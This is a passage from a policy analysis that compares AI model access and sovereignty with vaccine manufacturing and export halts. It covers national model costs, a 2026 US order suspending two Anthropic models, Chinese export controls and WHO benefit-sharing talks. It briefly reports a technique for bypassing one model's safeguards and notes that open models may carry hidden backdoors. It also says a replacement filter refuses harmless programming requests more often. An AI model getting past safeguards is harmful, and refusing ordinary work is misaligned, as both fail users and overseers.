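These matches are rough, and the last two rest on the developers' own comparisons. The three models trained from scratch were still ten to fourteen months behind the older models they are matched with in the table. For Apertus and Sarvam, the older model was open-weight and itself trailed the best closed models of its day. A state that downloads the best open-weight model is three to eight months behind the best closed models, so in general ability these states would have done better by downloading.

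Use is harder to measure than performance, and the signs are mixed. Sarvam released an earlier model, built on a French one, in May 2025, and Indian commentators mocked it for getting only a few hundred downloads in its first days. Meanwhile, India had become OpenAI's second-largest market. Sarvam has had more success selling to the state. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, hired it to provide a voice service in local languages on the agency's own machines. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes the shared service through which Apertus reaches the public. Computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia take turns answering users' questions. Taylor and Tan present this as a model for international cooperation but do not say how many people use it.

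### Public computing

Several governments also fund shared computing for researchers and start-ups. India's programme had gathered more than 38,000 chips by late 2025 and rented each out for about 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour, well below the market rate. Like Gavi's subsidy, this lowers local producers' costs, but they still have to find customers.

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 to help build up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have enough chips to train a model close to the frontier. No European programme has yet decided who would train such a model and who would use it.

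African plans are much smaller. Cassava Technologies, a company with data centres and fibre networks across the continent, said in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 in five countries within three or four years. The whole network would have about an eighth as many chips as one European gigafactory. It could run open-weight models for many public services and adapt them to African languages, but it could not train a frontier model. All of these programmes rely on imported chips, so they carry the same risk as a vaccine plant that imports its ingredients.

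### Filling, making, inventing

Hosting a foreign company's closed model in a local data centre is like filling vials with a foreign company's vaccine. In both cases, the last stage takes place locally, but the owner keeps control of the underlying product. Aspen's exports to Europe in 2021 show how little security this gives in a crisis, since the vaccine's owner decided where the doses went. The owner of a hosted model can similarly stop updating it or switch it off. Local staff learn to run a clean, reliable facility, a useful skill that Biovac has built on, but they don't learn how the product works.

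Making a vaccine's active substance is like adapting an open-weight model. The producer starts from someone else's invention, as Biovac does with the Korean cholera technology, and controls every step after that. Nobody abroad can stop the work as long as materials or chips last. Engineers who adapt a model learn to prepare data, test the results and find where a model fails, and they can apply those skills to the next open model. In 2025, Nigeria adapted Meta's Llama into a small model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian English.

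Inventing a vaccine corresponds to training a model from scratch. *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa's public health independence* (2026), by researchers at Wits University, argues that Africa needs its own expertise and intellectual property as well as factories. One South African team has turned a fungus found in compost into a cheap way of making new vaccines. Gavi's *From compost to clinic* presents this as a chance for Africa to design its own vaccines at about a dollar a dose. A vaccine's inventor can choose the disease, just as a model's trainer can choose the languages and the data. Afrigen's work falls between manufacturing and inventing, because it copied a vaccine's composition but had to invent the process for making it.

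Costs rise sharply at an earlier step in vaccines than in AI. Making the vaccine substance requires a plant that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and a regulator to inspect it. Adapting an open AI model costs little more than running it, and the sharp increase comes with training. An importing state can therefore get the security of the middle step much more cheaply in AI than in vaccines. The top step also adds less security in AI, because a country that already runs its own copy of an open model cannot lose it.

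### A budget for a middle-income state

A middle-income state that rented 1,000 H200 chips for a year to run an AI service for its schools would pay about $22 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, a fairly typical market rate in 2025. If each eight-chip server produces 10,000 tokens a second and an answer takes 500 tokens, the chips could produce 2,500 answers a second. Over a six-hour school day, that makes 54 million answers, enough for 2.7 million pupils to ask 20 questions each.

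The state can use those chips to host a closed model, run an open model it has adapted, or run a model it has trained. The training estimate assumes ten million chip-hours a year, with six million for a training run like Apertus's and four million for experiments. The staff and data figures are assumptions, with salaries of $50,000 for staff who host or adapt models and $100,000 for researchers who train them, because foreign companies compete for those researchers.

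| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Hosting a closed model | Adapting an open model | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that answer questions | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Chips for adapting or training | 0 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Staff (20, 60 and 100 people) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Local data and tests | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 24, plus the owner's fee | 28 | 62 |

Buying the same answers from a cheap closed model over the internet would cost about $4 million a year, at the earlier example's price of $1.60 per pupil. The state would pay a premium of roughly $24 million a year for a service that no foreign company can switch off. It can reduce that premium by using the machines for other work after school, such as translating documents or reading tax records. If the machines ran all day and all year, they could answer about seven times as many questions for the same rent.

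Adapting an open model costs about $4 million a year more than hosting a closed one, before counting the fee the closed model's owner would charge, which could easily exceed that difference. Adapting also gives the state more control and trains three times as many people. Hosting makes sense mainly when the closed model is much better at the task. That may be true for defending computer networks or handling very long files, but is less likely for schoolwork.

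Training a national model more than doubles the cost and probably produces a worse model than the free one. Even $62 million a year is about what Anthropic spent on computing every fourteen hours in the third quarter of 2026. A single training run to match the frontier would cost several times that amount.

### When building is worth it

The best argument for building locally is that it protects a state against losing a foreign supplier. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues in a 2026 commentary that the main question for importing states is how to stay able to change models. A state with its own computers, engineers and tests can switch suppliers within weeks. By this argument, the protection comes from the people and the computers, and a model trained at home adds little.

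A country that trains its own model can inspect the training data, which is rarely possible when it adapts an open-weight model because few publishers reveal their data. ORF Middle East notes that a permissive licence does not remove biases or hidden backdoors. A defence ministry or a court might therefore want a model whose whole history it can inspect. However, the Swiss have already published such a model, Apertus, and other countries can check its data without paying for their own training runs.

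Language is a good reason to build locally, because companies in producing states have little to gain from serving a language with a few million poor speakers. But most of the benefit comes from collecting good text and speech, writing tests and adapting an existing model. If a state publishes this material, foreign developers may train on it too, and their models will then handle the language better. The data also keep their value after the model is out of date.

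Bargaining strength is a weaker reason for a country to train its own model. In negotiations over routine services, threatening to switch to a downloaded open model works just as well. A national model a year or more behind the frontier can't replace the best one, so it gives the country little leverage in negotiating for frontier access.

The main argument against training a national model is that it would soon be out of date. If Biovac's cholera vaccine is approved in 2028, it will probably still protect children in 2040, and the plant could recover its costs over those years. Each new generation of a national model would need another grant.

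Taylor and Tan think states should share this cost. They propose an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments created together in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. Its members would jointly train a family of open base models, and their own companies and universities could then move up to 70 per cent of their training budgets into adapting them. Afrigen's programme is similar, since one centre develops the process for fifteen firms. If ten states each contributed the $40 million or so that training adds to the budget above, they would have about $400 million a year, enough for one large training run. They would also have to agree on where to put the machines, which languages to prioritise and who may use the models.

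Pooling does not bring in users. Aspen had everything it needed except orders, and a national model with respectable benchmark scores can fail in the same way. In May 2026, Gavi proposed buying doses from start-ups before they can compete on price. A government could do something similar for AI by committing its own schools, clinics and offices to a local service for several years, provided the service passes tests that teachers and nurses helped write. If civil servants still use ChatGPT on their own phones a year later, the government has paid for a model with too little demand.

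## When a producing state stops exports

African governments began planning vaccine plants because doses they were promised in 2021 did not arrive on time. The governments of the countries with vaccine factories decided whose orders came first. In June 2026 the American government made a comparable decision about two AI models, though for a different reason, and reversed it after eighteen days.

### The queue for COVID-19 vaccines

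Contracts signed in 2020 largely settled who would get vaccines first. Britain ordered 100 million doses from AstraZeneca that May. In July the United States ordered 100 million from Pfizer and BioNTech for $1.95 billion, with an option on 500 million more. Nobody yet knew which vaccines would work, so rich governments ordered several. By mid-November, according to a study in the medical journal BMJ, governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved just over half of them.

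COVAX was meant to prevent this. Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, a fund for developing vaccines against epidemics, set it up in April 2020 so that rich and poor countries could buy vaccines together, share the risk that some would fail, and receive doses at the same pace. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich members could still sign their own contracts, and most did. COVAX became mainly a donor-funded scheme for 92 poorer countries. It had raised about $2.4 billion by the end of 2020, while the American vaccine programme had started with about $10 billion.

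Producing states then controlled what left their territory. The United States never formally banned vaccine exports, but its contracts required manufacturers to fill federal orders first, and hardly any doses went abroad before the spring of 2021. That March it lent Mexico and Canada about four million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which American regulators had not authorised.

The European Union exported far more. At the end of January 2021, days after AstraZeneca warned that it would deliver less than planned, the European Commission began to require authorisation for each shipment. It exempted shipments to COVAX's poorer members. The EU approved nearly every request, though Italy stopped 250,000 doses on their way to Australia. By October the EU had exported more than a billion doses, but only about 87 million of them went to poorer countries through COVAX. Most of the rest went to buyers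 with their own contracts.

India's halt hurt COVAX most because the scheme relied heavily on the Serum Institute. India had sent about 60 million doses abroad by late March 2021, when infections began to climb steeply. The government stopped clearing shipments without publishing a ban. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum and was expecting up to 90 million more for March and April. In mid-May, when India was recording several hundred thousand new infections a day, UNICEF reported that COVAX was about to ship its 65 millionth dose and should by then have reached 170 million. Large shipments from Serum did not resume until late November.

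The table gives rounded shares of all the doses that health workers had given by two dates in 2021.

| Countries by income | Share of world population | Share of doses by early April | Share of doses by the end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and upper-middle | 48% | 87% | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 13% | 29% |
| Low | 9% | 0.2% | 1% |

The lower-middle-income group gained most during the year, largely because it includes India, which vaccinated its people mostly from its own factories. China, in the upper-middle-income group, also relied mostly on its own factories. Low-income countries had no such factories. In early April almost one person in four had received a dose in high-income countries, compared with one in more than 500 in low-income ones.

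In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, so it reached less than half its original goal on time. Donations made up part of the gap. In June the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had promised 870 million doses, half of them by the end of the year. Many donated doses arrived at short notice and close to their expiry date, and Nigeria destroyed about a million that December.

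### Could any scheme have done better?

Joining COVAX did not oblige a government to wait its turn for vaccines, and a state that halted exports faced no penalty. The scheme depended on governments choosing to share when sharing was politically hardest. A health minister who sent vaccines abroad in February 2021, with hospitals full at home, would have had to defend the decision to patients' families, who could vote against the government, unlike people waiting in Malawi. India's government faced the same pressure when infections surged, and opposition politicians attacked it for the doses it had already exported.

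Defenders of COVAX reply that no scheme could have overcome these pressures. A treaty would have met opposition from the same ministers, and no international body could have collected doses from a factory in Pune against the Indian government's wishes. India halted exports while leading the campaign to suspend vaccine patents on behalf of poorer countries, so a lack of sympathy for them does not explain the halt. COVAX was also fast compared with earlier vaccine programmes. Ghana received its first shipment eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating, whereas pneumococcal vaccine took nearly two decades to reach half the children in poorer countries. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, including about three-quarters of those that low-income countries received.

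The reply is convincing for the first few months, when there were too few doses to protect the elderly anywhere. It is less convincing for the second half of 2021, when several rich countries were offering third doses to their own people while only about a quarter of Africa's health workers were fully vaccinated. By then a rich government could have given COVAX its place in a manufacturer's queue with little political damage, but few did. No design for COVAX would have stopped India from putting Indians first, but COVAX could have reduced its dependence on any one government by ordering from factories in more countries. That would have required much more money in the summer of 2020.

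### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The first restriction on the newest AI models in 2026 came from an originator, Anthropic. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. American customers outside the programme could not use it either.

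On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and security. It set up a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws and planned a voluntary review system. Developers could let security agencies see their models up to 30 days before release, but the agencies would have no power to approve or block it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A clause in the order rules out reading it as creating mandatory licensing.

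On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Britain's AI Security Institute and other bodies helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred every foreign national from both models, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter followed a report of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older Claude models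 kept running.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The partners that regained access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access on 30 June, when the department withdrew the order altogether. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

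Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the changes and promises the company had made in the meantime. A new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious misuse and computing power for their research. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Foreign customers got back a slightly different product, on terms that an American company and the American government had settled.

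OpenAI had intended to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group in Washington, describes these partners as American companies. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI had received no formal order like Anthropic's, but customers in Jakarta or Lagos still waited twelve days while others used the model.

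### Why it was new to call remote use an export

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends a listed item abroad. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, without publishing a rule. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and Anthropic received one.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry.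 However, the regulation concerns particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreigner.

The department also had to treat remote use of a model as an export, although the model stays on its American server. It had told companies in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies that sell computing services abroad had relied on those opinions. The closest precedent for AI, the January 2025 rule that the Trump administration dropped, would have controlled weights, which a customer can take away. A bill to extend export law to remote access was still before Congress in June, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power.

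The order covered foreign employees in the United States because American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner, even on US territory, as an export to that person's country. Applied to AI models, this rule could cover a Kenyan engineer in California as well as a ministry in Nairobi.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. American courts seldom rule on an order that is no longer in force, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. If the case ends for that reason, the department's theory will remain untested, and the department could use it again. *Just Security*, a law and policy journal, had judged that courts would quickly stop any attempt to build a licensing system on the June executive order, noting that it invokes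 no statute that would allow one. The department avoided that obstacle by using export law instead.

An importing state has little legal recourse. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans on goods, but they allow temporary bans to relieve critical shortages of essential products, and they let a state restrict exports to protect its own security. The WTO's agreement on services has a security exception too. No government brought a WTO case over the 2021 vaccine export halts. Even a successful case would have taken years, and the order on Fable lasted less than three weeks.

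### An unpublished framework

The executive order had given officials until 1 August to write the voluntary review system. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but would not disclose the system's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. On 4 August the White House met leading technology companies, and details began to leak. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the system would not cover cheaper open models. That would favour importing states, which rely most on such models.

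Large developers had seen the White House framework for testing AI models, but open-source developers had largely been left out, and a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours established companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry abroad therefore can't tell whether a review will delay its access to a new model by 30 days or prevent it.

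Since the summer the American government has not publicly repeated the June order. Anthropic released the next versions of its models on 9 November. Fable 5.2 was made generally available, and cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The main new American restriction of the autumn was the November rule on chips.

### China's draft controls

China has moved more slowly and in a different direction. In July Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to alarm about Mythos and says they also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

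On 16 October two ministries published a draft revision of China's list of controlled technologies. It would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover technologies that few importing states would expect to buy: the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems.

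The draft does not cover remote use through APIs, websites, apps or online software, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also excludes technology already made public through open releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters must already register certain transfers. On 22 October a social media account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so for open releases and overseas licences, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

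The two producing states have therefore claimed control over different forms of access. The American order covered even customers who only typed questions into a web page. The Chinese draft covers putting a model on a server abroad, which is the form of access that is hardest to take back. A country that moved its public services from an American API to downloaded Chinese weights after June would need Beijing's permission for its next download, though it could keep everything it already had.

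If China stopped publishing open models, the loss to importing states would depend on who else publishes them. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo trailed the best Chinese open model by about three months in early December, so importing states would at first lose about three months of progress. Some American companies publish models to compete with Chinese developers, so the loss would grow if those companies then had less reason to publish.

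China's commerce ministry gives misuse as one reason for the controls, including systems that can write and alter malicious software by themselves. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing also wants to show that it can cut off the flow, though it is not doing so. The ministry denies aiming at any country and calls the revision routine. Thorbecke's reading fits the text better, because a government worried mainly about hackers would be unlikely to leave the same models available online. The draft is also milder than the limits reported in July, which may mean that the companies successfully defended their foreign business.

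### Why governments stop exports, and for how long

India stopped exporting vaccines because Indians needed them. A halt of this kind ends when supply catches up, and by November 2021 the Serum Institute was making more than 200 million doses a month, roughly three times its output in the spring. Importing states can do little about such a halt except have other suppliers. Chips are scarce enough that an AI developer could put its home customers first for the same reason, but none of the government measures of 2026 were a response to a shortage.

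Fear of misuse has almost no counterpart in vaccine exports, because vaccines cannot be used to attack targets such as power grids. A restriction based on this fear can end quickly, once the company repairs its safeguards or weaker models catch up and pose the same danger. But each new model raises the fear again. An importing state can address it in advance, for instance by showing that it controls who uses a model and keeps records of what they do with it.

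Governments used exports for bargaining in 2021 too. In March the EU changed its rules so that officials could consider whether a country receiving European doses was exporting any vaccines or ingredients in return. The change was aimed largely at Britain. A restriction used for bargaining can last as long as it is useful, and it may end in a deal unrelated to health or AI. Governments can also have mixed motives. The order on Fable began with a security worry and ended with Anthropic offering the government staff, early access and computing power.

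| Measure | Warning given | Duration | What importing states still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's halt to vaccine exports, 2021 | None | About eight months | Doses already delivered |
| American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Eighteen days | Older models, including Anthropic's |
| Limited start of GPT-5.6 | None | Twelve days | Older models |
| China's draft controls | One month for comments | Not final | Online use and all published models |

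A halt to vaccine exports takes effect within days, but clinics can keep using the doses they have. Several African countries got through April and May of 2021 on their first COVAX shipments and then ran out, some with people still waiting for a second dose. Users of an online model have no stock to use, and Anthropic shut off Fable within hours. Access to a model also returns much faster. Fable was back the day after the government lifted its order, whereas the Serum Institute needed months to rebuild COVAX's supply.

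The damage in June was limited because the models had been available for only three days, and hardly any hospital or tax office could have come to depend on them. A similar order on a model that public services had used for a year would do far more harm, especially if it covered older versions. Contracts with two American companies would offer little protection, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had to restrict their newest models in the same month. A second supplier would protect the importing state better if it answered to a different government, or if its model ran on the state's own machines.

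Americans also lost access under the order, which gave them a reason to object. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners. The exemptions of 26 June came closer to that, because American organisations got Mythos back first. Developers are likely to get better at verifying their users, partly because governments will ask them to. When they do, a government will be able to stop exports of an AI model with as little trouble at home as it had when it withheld vaccines.

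### The security case and its critics

The argument for controls starts with the models' capabilities. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A hostile intelligence service could open accounts through front companies, so a ban limited to listed countries would be easy to evade. Because access is remote, officials can restore it in a day if a precautionary halt proves mistaken, whereas a successful attack on a hospital network does lasting harm.

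A head start for defenders can also help importing states. Hospitals in Accra run much of the same commercial software as hospitals in Ohio, so when a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in that software, it fixes the flaw for both. A tax system or telephone network built by local firms doesn't benefit, because nobody in the programme is checking it.

Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objects that this order lacked a transparent process and rested on a weak finding. The company tested older and less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do what the report described. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a government that withdrew a model over one narrow gap would have to stop nearly every release. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has published no evidence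 to counter its account. The case for having such a power is therefore stronger than the case for how officials used it in June.

Critics on the left and right in Washington have reached a similar conclusion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. It objects to secret standards that would let a president favour friendly companies or deny a model to political opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's article had called the executive order an involuntary licensing system from the start. According to the business news site PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had hired too few experts and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*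 (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, warns that the limits could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad.

Of these warnings, Stratfor's matters most to importing states because it gives Washington a commercial reason to keep exports open, though that reason weakens with each restriction Beijing adds. The Center for American Progress proposes remedies such as mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a vote in Congress to overturn a ban. These would make American decisions slower and more predictable, which would help foreign ministries plan. But members of Congress answer to American voters, and none of the proposals would require them to warn a foreign government or hear its objections before a model is shut off.

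## Bargaining for a share: pathogen samples and AI benefits

Importing states have no vote in Washington or Beijing, so they can influence what those governments allow to be exported only if they have something that producing states want. In health, they found something to bargain with in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a flu virus.

### Indonesia keeps its viruses

Since the 1950s, national laboratories had sent flu viruses free to a network that the World Health Organization coordinates, and the network had passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had no claim on that vaccine and could not expect to buy much of it in a pandemic.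 It stopped sending samples, arguing that a state owns the viruses on its territory.

The refusal endangered Indonesians too, because the WHO's laboratories could no longer check whether the virus was becoming able to spread between people. But it forced other governments to negotiate, and in 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a company that receives them signs a contract with the WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price, or licensing a manufacturer in a developing country. Companies that use the WHO's flu laboratory network also pay a total of $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the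 framework began.

GSK, Sanofi and other large makers have signed such contracts. No flu pandemic has since tested whether they could deliver if their home governments wanted every dose.

Indonesia's position was strong because companies needed the physical virus. But in January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine without a virus sample, using a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had put online. A country that wants something in return for a new virus now has to control the sequence as well as the samples, and a published sequence is as hard to take back as published model weights.

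### A fifth of production, on paper

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would extend the flu bargain to other diseases. According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, developing countries had feared handing over pathogens and data and then missing out on the resulting vaccines, as they had early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a fixed share of production as one of their key requests.

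They got it in Article 12 of the agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It must donate at least 10 per cent and reserve the rest of the share for the WHO at affordable prices. A fifth of the COVID-19 vaccines made in 2021 would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year.

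The promise covers only the manufacturers that take part, and the percentages apply only in a pandemic emergency, the WHO's highest level of alarm. The article sets no share for a lesser emergency, such as the mpox outbreak of 2024. It also does not forbid governments to halt exports. The parties only recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, so India could stop shipments again as it did in 2021.

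Technology transfer was the last point negotiators settled, after more than 24 hours of continuous work. Some countries wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted obligations. Under Article 11, states promote the transfer of technology and know-how "as mutually agreed", which leaves the decision with the technology's owner.

### The unfinished annex

None of this is in force. The agreement leaves the workings of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, known as PABS. PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that states can sign the agreement only after they have adopted the annex. Sixty of them must then ratify it for it to take effect.

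The annex was due in May 2026. At the start of that month WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time, and their assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), from 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target. By mid-November, nine rounds of talks had ended without an agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more will follow between January and March 2027. The Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits.

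Negotiators now disagree mainly about when a company becomes bound to share and who controls the data until then, rather than about the 20 per cent. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two competing proposals. In the Africa Group's "federated" model, the country that finds a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data, and users accept binding obligations before they get access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different conditions for different users. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that requiring full contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and drive scientists to other sources.

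In September nearly every regional group at the talks called for standard contracts with manufacturers. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had criticised this as a "transactional approach", according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Cullinan reports that the EU opposes such contracts, but Buder explains more precisely that both models include binding contracts, and that the EU would put only minimum requirements in the annex and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. That would give companies much more room to bargain. Basic terms also remain open. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the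 draft discussed in September still carried a note on whether to exclude flu viruses from its definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love, who directs the campaign group KEI, argues that withholding pathogen samples gives developing countries unreliable leverage, because companies can often get the pathogen elsewhere, and that tying data to benefits hampers the science. It is also hard to prove that a company used a particular sample. Love would instead enforce benefit sharing when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, since governments have real power over it then. But governments of the largest markets would have to impose the condition, and they have the least reason to.

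The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it will not be bound by the annex. It has also asked African governments to promise it samples and sequence data directly in new health aid agreements. A government that accepts gets money now but makes the collective bargain less valuable for everyone else.

### Why anyone would share AI

AI importers have no obvious equivalent of a virus sample, so proposals to share AI usually start from why producing states or companies might want to share it. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three reasons in a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Sharing could speed up growth in poorer countries, which might otherwise lose their advantage in labour-intensive work to automation. It could support technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own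 needs. It could also serve the interests of producing states, which might offer access to gain allies, new markets or compliance with safety standards.

The first two motives depend on generosity, but the third can support a bargain. Dennis and colleagues cite the idea of an AI version of Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Under the AI version, states would get access in return for accepting safety rules and helping to stop dangerous models from spreading. Some sharing needs no bargain because it protects the giver. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, since a collision in orbit harms everyone. AI tools that defend computer networks are the closest parallel, because attacks cross borders.

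A state or company that produces AI could share the resources for developing it, access to finished systems, or money. Dennis and colleagues list five general obstacles to sharing, which affect these three kinds of benefit differently. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway, and it may fail because the parties' interests conflict. It may also increase risks, give way to the producing state's other foreign-policy aims, or become a means of coercion.

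Development resources include chips, data, training methods and skilled people. Sharing them would do the most for self-determination, and producing states guard them most closely, as the United States does with its chip rules. Sharing them could also make competition more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues point to a model of AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so that a follower who would have given up competes instead.

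For a school that can already buy a cheap model, shared access to finished AI systems adds only a subsidy. If a ministry wants the newest model for cyber defence, the producing state may fear misuse. Both recipients could be exposed to coercion. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around a benefit and then loses it may be more vulnerable than if it had never had it.

Proceeds from AI could reach poor countries through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a development fund, such as the one a UN advisory body proposed in 2024. Sharing money does not give anyone a dangerous capability, but the companies would first have to make profits and agree to share them, and the recipients would still depend on foreign models.

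Wiaterek and Snoeij are more pessimistic about producing states. They argue that governments restrict AI because it has military as well as civilian uses, and that private frontier companies see too little profit in poorer countries. They also blame a lack of common rules on intellectual property and transparency, and weak infrastructure and skills in importing states. Events since they wrote in April 2025, most clearly the American order of June 2026, support their point about security. Their point about profit has held up less well in large markets. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of a paid plan, and Google offered customers of the telecoms company Jio eighteen months of a Gemini subscription. Malawi has had no such offers, and the profit problem may well be as serious there as Wiaterek and Snoeij say.

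Importing states can also argue that the world owes them a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five grounds for everyone's moral claim to benefit: human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, the shared stock of knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They cite Volvo as a company that acted accordingly in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

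The human-rights argument starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this right may cover only some technologies, that it is unclear whether companies or only governments bear the duty, and that the argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. They also accept that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing anyone's rights. Campaigners for HIV drugs could point to patients who would die without a particular pill, but campaigners for frontier AI would find it hard to name people in that position. That would change if an AI system became the best available means of diagnosis in places without doctors.

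### What importing states could withhold

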